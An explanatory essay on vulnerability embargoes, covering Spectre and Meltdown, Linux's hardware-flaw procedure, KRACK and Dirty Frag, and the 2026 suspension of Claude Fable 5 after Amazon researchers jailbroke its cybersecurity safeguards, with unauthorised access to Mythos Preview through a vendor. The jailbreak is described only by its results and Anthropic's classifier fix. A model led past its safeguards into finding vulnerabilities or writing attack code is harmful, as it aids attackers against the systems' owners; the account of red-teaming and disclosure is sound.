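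In *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, Schneier wrote that ordinary users had to update their antivirus software, then their operating system, then their computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and carries new microcode. The antivirus update was necessary because some antivirus programs blocked the operating system's patch or crashed the computer. The firmware update depended on the computer's manufacturer. Intel had released a firmware fix for a different flaw in November 2017, but some manufacturers had been unable to get it to their customers.

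The microcode then turned out to be faulty. Intel admitted that it caused unexpected restarts on two older processor families, and a couple of days later acknowledged similar problems on newer ones. On 22 January, Intel asked computer makers, cloud hosts, software companies and end users to stop installing the current versions (statement reproduced in Firmware Security, *Intel*, 2018). Giret (2018), in *Meltdown*, called this a complete reversal of its earlier guidance. Customers who had followed the security advice most promptly were therefore the most likely to have unstable machines.

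Some other early patches were also faulty. Manion's testimony lists Windows updates that prevented some AMD computers from starting, and a patch for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 that let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. The flaw in that patch was arguably worse than Meltdown, which only let an attacker read memory. US-CERT also first directed people to advice that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, although, as Schneier noted, there was no unaffected processor to buy. It later told them to install the patches. Manion blamed the faulty patches on the technical difficulty of the flaws and, in some cases, on lack of time, so a longer or wider embargo might not have prevented all of them.

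Patches that worked still made computers slower. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) compared the speed of scientific programs before and after patching. Jobs on a single machine slowed by 2 to 3%, and jobs spread over several machines by 5 to 11%. A few specific functions lost as much as 74% of their performance. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found that the slowdown was hard to avoid even on dedicated systems, where security mattered less. A busy cloud host might have to buy more servers to do the same work.

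This meant the updates were not worth installing for some users. Manion advised people to consider carefully whether they needed them. The flaws were most dangerous to shared systems such as clouds, and an individual might gain little from patching. Operators of industrial control systems needed to test the patches thoroughly first, since an unexpected restart in a factory could do more harm than the flaws.

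### The argument over a small circle

The chipmakers defended the embargo as normal practice. In a letter to Congress, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*, Intel argued that telling operators of critical infrastructure sooner would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. Arm used similar reasoning with its customers. Within ten days, it told the companies that designed their own processors, because only they could check those designs. It waited until January 2018 to tell companies that used Arm's finished designs, because it could develop the mitigations for them.

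Doerr said at Black Hat that "the more people you add, the higher the likelihood of a leak is". He was amazed that the secret had lasted so long with thousands of people working on it. Cook agreed that the companies had handled notification badly but thought the embargo itself had been fairly successful. He pointed out that if the news had broken in July 2017, there would have been no fixes for months.

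That is a good argument for secrecy in July, but a weaker one for keeping the same people out in December, when the companies had tested fixes and needed others to install them. Intel's test was whether an organisation could help develop a fix. Joyent might have contributed nothing to the microcode, but it could have used a few weeks to test patches, plan restarts and prepare support staff. It would not have needed every detail. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat suggested different levels of disclosure for different parties. Microsoft and Amazon were already doing something like this with their cloud customers when they announced maintenance for early January without explaining why.

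Kroah-Hartman and other developers had a different objection, that the secrecy had made the fixes worse. The people who could have found mistakes in the Spectre patches either had not heard of the flaw or could not talk to each other. Robinson had to press for other Linux companies to be included, even though they helped develop the fixes. This seems to me the most damaging criticism, because it applies even if the only goal is to have good patches ready on time.

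Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had worried too much about leaks. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, CERT/CC had usually told a wider group, and he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had notified and none by US-CERT. But a scheduled warning to governments might still have come too late, because Microsoft's programme for governments gives them five days' notice, and Spectre and Meltdown became public six days earlier than planned.

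How the secret came out doesn't settle the argument. The clues came from the public work on Linux and Windows and from an engineer at AMD, which had known since June. Leaving out the BSD projects and the smaller clouds did nothing to prevent that, though nobody can know whether one of them would have leaked the secret sooner. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) took a harsher view of the companies' motives, arguing that hardware vendors have strong incentives to delay disclosure and play down the risk, and that an outside authority should mediate.

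### The Linux procedure for hardware flaws

Linux developers already had a routine for flaws in their own software. A security team brings in whoever it needs and publishes the fix as soon as it is ready. If it has to coordinate with others, it accepts an embargo of 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Those limits were too short for a processor flaw that took several companies months to repair. Chipmakers' lawyers also wanted non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which the kernel community could not sign because it is not a formal organisation.

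In a debate among kernel developers, Lutomirski (2018, *Handling of embargoed security issues*) argued that the main problem with Spectre and Meltdown was that "we weren't allowed to have a sane process". In a later message, which Gleixner quoted in his reply, Lutomirski asked for "the opposite of an NDA". Developers would promise to keep the secret in return for explicit permission to talk to each other, a fixed end date, and the right to refuse an extension.

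The kernel developers adopted a procedure along these lines in August 2019. Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* sets out the current version. A chipmaker or researcher reports a hardware flaw to three security officers, currently Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner. All three are fellows of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, so they do not work for a company that sells processors or a version of Linux. The officers create an encrypted mailing list for the flaw and choose developers who know the affected code. These developers agree to a memorandum of understanding instead of an NDA. Anyone who breaks it is removed from the case and excluded from future ones.

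The person who reports the flaw should also list everyone else who knows or ought to know, so that developers can consult their counterparts at other companies. If the team needs another expert, the reporting company has five working days to object, and silence counts as consent. Gleixner's original text in *Documentation/process* had no such deadline. Developers may not discuss the flaw outside the list or test patches on their employers' shared computers. The embargo should last only as long as the technical work requires, so companies should not prolong it to suit a conference talk. When it ends, the developers publish the fixes to everyone at the same time.

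The procedure directly addresses the way Intel kept developers apart in 2017, but it would have helped Joyent much less. In 2023, Cook clarified in *Documentation* that the list only coordinates fixes and gives nobody advance notice. That is fair to small hosts in one sense, because no customer can buy its way onto the list. But a small host still learns of a flaw on the same day as attackers, and then has to test the patch, which at best will work the first time, and restart its servers.

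Chipmakers also have to choose to use the procedure. When Gleixner submitted it, he quoted someone at a hardware company whose manager did not want to "bet his job on the list keeping things secret". He added that the company had leaked numerous times, while the kernel security team never had. The first version left blanks for Intel, AMD and Arm to each name an ambassador, an employee who helps colleagues follow the rules. All three have since named one.

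### Later processor embargoes

Relations improved even before the procedure existed. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm told the affected users of its finished designs about a month before publication and briefed the US government in advance. For Foreshadow, a related flaw in Intel processors that became public in August 2018, Intel told Linux developers earlier and let everyone involved talk to each other. Gleixner wrote on Ksummit-discuss that he still had some difficulty getting key people included, but he considered it a minor nuisance by comparison. Kroah-Hartman agreed that "Intel has gotten better at this". By 2019, Gleixner described the handling of later flaws as "almost business as usual", although lawyers still made it painful to bring in experts.

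Embargoes since then have varied. *Fallout* (2019) describes another Intel flaw, which its discoverers reported on 31 January 2019 and kept secret until 14 May at Intel's request. They also told AMD, Arm and IBM, which each found that their own processors were not vulnerable. *You Cannot Always Win the Race* (2022) showed that one of AMD's defences against Spectre was unreliable. The researchers told AMD in November 2021, and AMD agreed to publish on 8 March 2022, the same day as another team with related findings. AMD reported a further case to the Linux community only eleven days before that date, about as much notice as the BSD projects had in 2017.

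The disclosure of a flaw in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, was wider and more orderly. The flaw let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory, including a language model's answers. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) recounts that the security company Trail of Bits went to CERT/CC in September 2023, and that CERT/CC contacted all the major manufacturers. Google, Microsoft and other software companies joined later. The manufacturers had 125 days to test their products and prepare fixes, including one extension that moved publication from 11 December to 16 January, and the embargo held until then. However, a coordinator cannot force the companies it warns to respond, and Apple did not do so until three days before the embargo ended.

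Better coordination has not fixed the original problem either. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) concluded that the processors then on sale still had little protection against Spectre-type attacks, and that some of that protection slowed them prohibitively. The underlying design remained, so the next researcher to find a variant would have to start another embargo.

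## What happened downstream when Claude Fable 5 was suspended?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer, less than five hours after receiving a written order from the US government. Anthropic could switch off a model that customers were already using, which Intel could not do with the flawed processors it had sold. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and it stayed offline until 1 July.

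### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Cloud providers offered Fable 5 from the first day. AWS (2026) offered it through Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced it for Google Cloud in *Claude Fable 5*, and Microsoft added it to Foundry and GitHub Copilot.

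Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a jailbreak. With its safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that demonstrated an attack, according to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

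Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. If the fix was due in 90 minutes, Anthropic could hardly have chosen that option, because it had to train a new classifier to block the technique.

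The deadline passed with both models still online. The written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees export controls, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone.

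### The night of the suspension

Several outside records give the timing. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) reproduces the notice from Anthropic's status page, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the one from AWS. A separate IsDown log (2026) lists Anthropic's other incidents. In *13th June 2026*, Willison (2026) reports running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces a notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company that lets its customers call AI models through its service.

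| US Eastern time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page | Pulsetic |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works in Anthropic's own apps | Willison |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | IsDown |
| 9:59 p.m. | Requests from customers' programs to Anthropic start to fail | Willison |
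| 10:03 p.m. | Anthropic reports a rise in errors on Claude Opus 4.8 | IsDown |
| 4:25 a.m., 13 June | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | Pingoru |

A customer watching Anthropic's status page therefore had about 70 minutes' notice. In London it was 1:50 a.m. Anthropic had known for three and a half hours that an order was in force, and since 1 p.m. that one was likely. It spent at least part of that time arguing with officials. An earlier warning would have helped integrators, though Anthropic may have hoped until late in the evening that no warning would be needed.

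According to the AWS notice, Anthropic "asked" AWS to revoke access to the model on Bedrock for all users in all regions, so Anthropic's hold depended on AWS carrying it out. AWS seems to have acted quickly, but customers could easily have missed its notice because IsDown labelled the incident "minor". Pulsetic gave Anthropic's incident the same label. Engineers who had set alerts only for serious outages would not have received one when the model became completely unavailable.

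People who used Claude through Anthropic's own apps could switch models most easily. 9to5Mac reported Anthropic's instructions, which said that new sessions would run on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, but sessions already running on Fable 5 would end with an error. The error could be a nuisance in a short chat, but users could lose significant work in a long task. AWS had advertised Fable 5 as able to work for extended periods without intervention, so some customers had probably left it working when it stopped. Nobody seems to have counted how many lost work.

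Integrators had to change their own programs. Any engineer who read the error in Willison's log would understand it, as it included a link to Anthropic's statement and a sentence recommending Opus 4.8. But its code was 404, the standard web code for something a server cannot find. A program set up to switch models only during an outage might have treated this as a misspelt model name and shown the customer an error.

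Opus 4.8 began to produce more errors than usual four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. The log does not record a cause. The errors may well have come from many users switching to Opus 4.8 at once, although it had had similar trouble on 8 June. If so, the advice to keep a fallback model has a weakness, because a developer that recommends the same fallback to everybody can overload it when they all switch together.

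### How companies in the middle passed on the news

GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement the same day to tell customers that Fable 5 was suspended throughout Copilot. It also listed the Claude models that still worked, apologised, and linked to Anthropic's statement. This gave customers enough information to understand the problem and choose a replacement.

Other notices were less useful. Vercel's AI Gateway lets programmers use models from many developers through one connection. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel gave the correct reason for the suspension and admitted that it did not know if or when the model would return. Netlify posted its notice nearly six and a half hours after Anthropic's cut-off. It marked the incident "resolved" on 15 June, although Fable 5 would be unavailable for another two weeks. Netlify may have meant only that its own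 service had no fault left to repair, but a customer could reasonably have thought the model was back.

A third gateway gave a different reason. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* attributed the suspension to "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic" and did not mention the government. The notice has no date, so it may concern a separate disagreement. If it was about the June order, it could have made customers worry that they had broken Anthropic's rules. The gateway returned error 410, which normally means that something is permanently gone, although the notice called the suspension temporary. Its routing system also skipped Fable 5 automatically, so some customers may have received answers from another model without noticing.

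Microsoft's launch post for Foundry still has no note about the suspension, and neither Microsoft nor Google seems to have published a statement for the cloud customers who lost the model. They may have emailed those customers.

These records document errors, interrupted sessions and hurried changes of model. There is less evidence for claims of greater damage. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quoted Al Carns, a British MP, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Carns may well be right, but no hospital has publicly described any harm from losing it. The French politicians Édouard Philippe and Bruno Retailleau warned that a country that depends on foreign technology can be cut off from it. That is a serious argument about dependence on American companies, but it isn't evidence of the suspension's effects.

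The model was available only from Tuesday to Friday, which must have limited the damage. Few companies could have tested it and come to rely on it in that time. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually, and business customers could not use it until an administrator turned it on. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that probably counts everyone who could have chosen it. The same order would have been far more disruptive a year after release.

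### The return of the two models

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government approved its return to a set of US organisations, roughly 100 of them according to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The order of return makes sense for a control based on nationality, because Anthropic already knew who these customers were. Its foreign partners had to wait, including companies that had been using Mythos to defend their systems.

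Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed on 1 July that the model was responding on Bedrock. Vercel restored it the same day, and GitHub announced its return to Copilot in a post on X, which traeai (2026) copied. Google Cloud and Foundry do not appear to have announced dates.

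Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in Claude app subscriptions at no extra cost for fourteen days, until 22 June, but the suspension took up ten of them. When the model returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After that, they had to buy credits to use it.

The model had not changed, but Anthropic had added the new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may still provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle a different one. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and opened a programme for researchers to report them.

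The safeguards now raise more false alarms, particularly in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say whether the safeguards still switched to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, as they had at launch. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) warned Vercel's customers that routine work might now trigger the classifiers and showed them how to name other Claude models as fallbacks. If an integrator switched Fable 5 back on without other changes, a product that worked on 12 June might have failed on some of the same requests.

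### Was the suspension proportionate?

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the administration's main public account. Nolan reported that Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials described the controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and paused access. Officials treated rival models differently because they believed none had reached the level of Mythos.

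The government may also have had an undisclosed reason. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. If officials had good evidence of an attack, the urgency would be much easier to defend.

Anthropic argued that the government had recalled a model over a flaw that gave attackers nothing new. It complained that the order contained no specific details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It later tested other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said the same standard would stop all developers from releasing new models, since nobody can yet make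 one immune to jailbreaks. It thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified. She thought the researchers had obtained help that defenders need every day. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, quoted her prediction that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. If Anthropic's 99% figure is accurate, she was wrong that the problem could not be fixed. The extra false alarms in debugging suggest that she was largely right about the model becoming less useful.

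Many security specialists agreed with her. Nearly 150 signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it. The signatories went too far when they argued that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, because only days earlier Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 as the model with the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. The critics' better argument is that Amazon's jailbreak did not unlock those abilities.

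On that narrower point the evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose. Amazon has not published its report, and the administration has not published a technical reply. The other part of the dispute is less clear-cut. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and that safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable. Officials then heard from the head of one of Anthropic's largest partners that the safeguards had a flaw, and they could not have known by Friday afternoon how extensive it was. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before launch. A pause of a few days for independent tests would have been reasonable.

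The government's actual order is harder to justify. The flaw had nothing to do with nationality, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order also didn't specify a test that Anthropic could pass to get its model back. Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June, and the controls stayed in place for another two weeks.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. They had fought over the Pentagon's use of Claude, though Sacks denied any connection to the suspension. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government approved it, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris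 as a "radical Democrat". So the jailbreak may have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It sold Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, its researchers found the jailbreak, and its chief executive reported it to the government. When the order came, AWS also had to carry out the suspension on Bedrock.

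As an investor, Amazon had good reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic had just filed to list its shares and a public fight with the government could only hurt it. As a distributor, Amazon lost a new product within days of launching it. Neither role gave Amazon an obvious motive to exaggerate the problem, which makes its warning more credible. Jassy may also not have expected such a drastic result. Sources told Herrera and Nolan that he had stressed concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. One Amazon engineer told them that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

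It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Herrera and Nolan's sources said the subject came up by chance. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. According to Kahn, it is also unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June, so Anthropic had at most two days to work on a fix before the government knew.

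That is much less than the 90 days Project Zero normally allows. But Amazon told officials, not the public, and Congress had criticised Intel for not telling officials about Spectre and Meltdown. Amazon could hardly wait as long as Project Zero does and also avoid the criticism Intel faced. It had no agreed rule on when a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model should tell the authorities.

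Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with the Treasury Secretary, but nothing on the public record suggests that AWS paused its own sales of Fable 5 before Anthropic asked it to. Its contract may not have allowed a pause, or its security researchers and sales staff may not have talked to each other. A distributor that believes a model is unsafe could at least warn its own customers. After the suspension, Amazon helped Anthropic and the government review the finding, and it joined Microsoft and Google in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

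### How the suspension compares with Spectre and Meltdown

Anthropic stopped Fable 5 on its own servers in one evening and needed only a few distributors to do the same. Chipmakers had no such central control in 2018, when companies had to get fixes onto huge numbers of separate machines and some owners never installed them. But Anthropic's shutdown also cut customers off from the model entirely, even though the great majority of its uses had nothing to do with hacking. Most of the computers patched in 2018 kept working, if more slowly.

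The warning before Fable 5's suspension in 2026 was much shorter than the warning before the disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown, but more equal. Chipmakers had seven months to prepare for that disclosure, the BSD projects had eleven days, and smaller cloud companies such as Joyent had none. Anthropic had a few hours before the suspension, and its customers had about one hour. Amazon knew of the jailbreak earlier, but there is no sign that it used the time to prepare its cloud customers. Late notice of Spectre left small hosts open to attack until they installed the patches, while late notice of the suspension left integrators with broken products but no added danger from the flaw.

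The suspension affected far fewer systems than the processor flaws, which were in chips from several manufacturers. It covered two models from one developer, and customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor the same night. However, Anthropic's own tests imply that these alternatives made the hold less effective. If GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could switch models as easily as a bank could. The companies that repaired Spectre at least tried to protect every affected product.

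Outsiders could check the Spectre fixes themselves, which is how researchers caught AMD's unreliable defence, but Anthropic's new classifier runs on servers that its customers cannot inspect. Anyone can send Fable 5 a request and see whether it refuses, but the 99% figure comes from Anthropic, which has not published the number or variety of its test prompts. Anthropic says researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and judged both versions "extraordinarily strong", including the one in place when the government ordered the suspension.

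## Why do embargoes and restricted access leak?

Outsiders worked out the Spectre and Meltdown secret from public clues, but there are other ways to lose one. The main causes are:

- A participant discloses the secret, deliberately or by mistake.
- A fix or a product document gives it away to somebody who reads it closely.
- An outsider independently finds the same flaw.
- Someone gets into a participant's systems, or into those of a supplier that the participant trusts.

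Telling fewer people about a flaw makes disclosures and break-ins less likely. It helps less when a fix reveals the flaw, because a single project that works in public can expose everyone else. It also doesn't prevent an outsider from finding the flaw independently.

jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* collects examples. In 2023, Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on a group of flaws called LogoFAIL eight days before the agreed date, then took it down. Dell once released a fix that linked to an AMD security bulletin, and outsiders could not tell whether Dell had broken an embargo or mislabelled a flaw of its own. In 2009, at least six researchers independently found the same flaw in Microsoft Windows. The essay also points out how many people at one company may see a report. Besides the developers who write the fix, there are the security team and two sets of managers,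 and perhaps lawyers and executives, which easily makes a couple of dozen.

### A simple model

Suppose n organisations know a secret, and each independently has probability q of leaking it in any given week. One organisation keeps the secret for one week with probability 1 − q, so all of them keep it for t weeks with probability (1 − q)^(nt).

No good measurement of q exists, so the figures here use an illustrative 0.2% a week. At that rate, an organisation that always had a secret to keep would leak about once every ten years.

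| Organisations | Weeks | Organisations × weeks | Chance that the secret survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 260 | 59% |
| 100 | 26 | 2,600 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 67% |
| 10, rising to 100 for the last two weeks | 26 | 440 | 41% |

The risk of a leak depends only on the number of organisations multiplied by the number of weeks, so a secret shared by a hundred companies for two weeks is slightly safer than one shared by ten for six months. The chance that the secret holds falls to one half after 35 weeks with ten organisations, and after three and a half weeks with a hundred.

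The last row is relevant to complaints like that of Joyent, a small cloud company that got no advance notice of Spectre. Telling ninety more companies two weeks before the end would cut the chance of a full-length embargo from 59% to 41%. That is a real drawback, but all the extra leaks would come in those two weeks, when the fixes should be nearly ready.

Assuming that companies leak independently can greatly overstate the risk for large groups. Companies in the same embargo may be careful or careless together, because they follow the same coordinator's rules or work on the same public code. Suppose half of all embargoes involve only companies that never leak, and the other half involve companies that each leak at 0.4% a week. The average is still 0.2%, but a hundred companies would now keep a secret for 26 weeks about half the time, instead of about one time in 180. This may partly explain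 why Spectre stayed secret for seven months among thousands of people. Manion's experience at CERT/CC, where very few of the organisations it warned ever leaked, also suggests that 0.2% is too high for an ordinary case. But those records include only the leaks that somebody noticed, and an employee who quietly passes a flaw to a government or a criminal leaves no public trace.

Some parties are more likely to leak than others. A chipmaker can keep a fix on its own computers until the agreed day, while an open-source project may have to publish it to work on it at all. The risk probably also rises towards the end of an embargo, as companies write announcements and send updates to customers. It is also hard to count how many parties have access, since a company that signs an agreement may have contractors who can see the same material.

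The model also omits people outside the embargo. If r is the weekly chance that an outsider finds the flaw and exposes or exploits it, the probability of keeping the secret must be multiplied by (1 − r)^t, which does not depend on n. With r at 5%, ten companies would have a 16% chance of keeping a secret for 26 weeks, down from 59%. A hundred companies would still have a 60% chance of keeping it for two weeks, down from 67%. A higher risk from outsiders therefore makes speed more important and the number of companies that know less important.

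### KRACK: a fix in public for 47 days

KRACK was a weakness in WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all secure Wi-Fi networks in 2017. It let an attacker within range read traffic that users believed was encrypted. Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered it with Frank Piessens at KU Leuven, began telling companies around 14 July 2017 and planned to publish around the end of August. Their replies showed that the fault was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so almost every manufacturer's products had it. Vanhoef then brought in CERT/CC, which warned a much larger group on 28 August. The flaw became public on 16 October, the same day Cryptography Engineering published *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017).

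OpenBSD learned of the flaw on 15 July. Its leader, Theo de Raadt, complained that holding back a finished fix for a month was "very discouraging" for volunteers. As a compromise, Vanhoef let the project release its patch on 30 August without explaining what it was for. He later called this a bad decision because others might have rediscovered the flaw by studying the patch. He said OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

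jericho.blog counts KRACK among its broken embargoes and blames OpenBSD for publishing "without regard to other vendors". That seems unfair, since the project had the discoverer's permission. Fichtner (2017), writing on a BSD users' mailing list, added that 30 August was in any case the end of August, the original deadline. The deadline had moved because the flaw turned out to affect so many more companies.

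The patch was public for 47 of the 49 days that most of those companies had to prepare. Nobody seems to have worked out the flaw from it. The KRACK embargo therefore held despite a serious exposure, perhaps because few people were reading OpenBSD's patches for clues or because of luck.

### Dirty Frag: an attack two days after the fix

The Linux developers were less lucky in May 2026 with Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that together let an ordinary user of a Linux computer take full control of it. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported both flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April, and sent patches to the Linux networking mailing list. A fix for one of the flaws entered the public code on 5 May, according to Kim, as quoted in Schaumann's *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026).

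On 7 May, Kim sent the full details to a private list for the companies and volunteers who package Linux for users. The embargo was to last until 12 May, but also on 7 May, a programmer who uses the name SiCk published a working attack on the flaw that the public fix had repaired.

SiCk (2026) explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the flaw had not leaked from inside the embargo. Brad Spengler, a security researcher who often points out significant changes to Linux, had drawn attention to the fix and compared it with Copy Fail, a serious flaw from the week before. SiCk read the change, saw what it repaired and wrote the attack without knowing that an embargo existed. SiCk apologised to Kim for undermining the work, but told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, 2026), "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into".

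The people on the private list agreed that Kim should now publish everything, five days early. The second flaw still had no fix in the kernel, and users of Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu, Amazon Linux and several other versions of Linux had no updates to install. They could protect themselves by turning off the affected parts of the system, but this also disabled IPsec, which many organisations use to secure data traffic, and AFS, a file-sharing system. By 11 May, Microsoft had seen a small number of attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. Perhaps because of the rush, the fix of 5 May had also accidentally exposed another flaw, which remained open for about nine days.

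The embargo failed largely because the fix for the flaw that SiCk exploited was public two days before Kim told the distributors about the flaw. By then, the embargo protected little more than the explanation. The kernel's own rules make this mistake easy. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* tells researchers not to contact the distributors' list until the maintainers have accepted a fix, because the list's embargo period starts with the first message. The safest time to warn distributors is therefore after the fix is accepted but before it is published.

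iTnews called Dirty Frag a case of parallel discovery, which is misleading, because SiCk started from somebody else's fix. SiCk also used no AI. A skilled person needed at most two days to turn a public repair into a public attack, and a criminal might have done it just as quickly without telling anyone. Attackers can be similarly quick with published attack code. Such code for Copy Fail appeared on 29 April, and by 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were using.

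### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A restriction on access to a model has to hold for as long as the model is considered dangerous, which may be much longer than an embargo lasts. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to about 50 organisations, but the restriction appears to have failed on the first day. Even if each organisation had only a 0.2% chance of letting an outsider in each week, the restriction would have had about an even chance of failing within seven weeks.

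Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. The group, who shared an interest in unreleased AI models, showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's outside vendors. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so the leak was partly an insider's abuse of trust.

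Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but nobody outside Anthropic could check what the group had asked the model to do. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* notes that the Reserve Bank of Australia was among the authorities that looked into the possible consequences for the financial system. Two days after Bloomberg's story, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation or the date it shut the group out.

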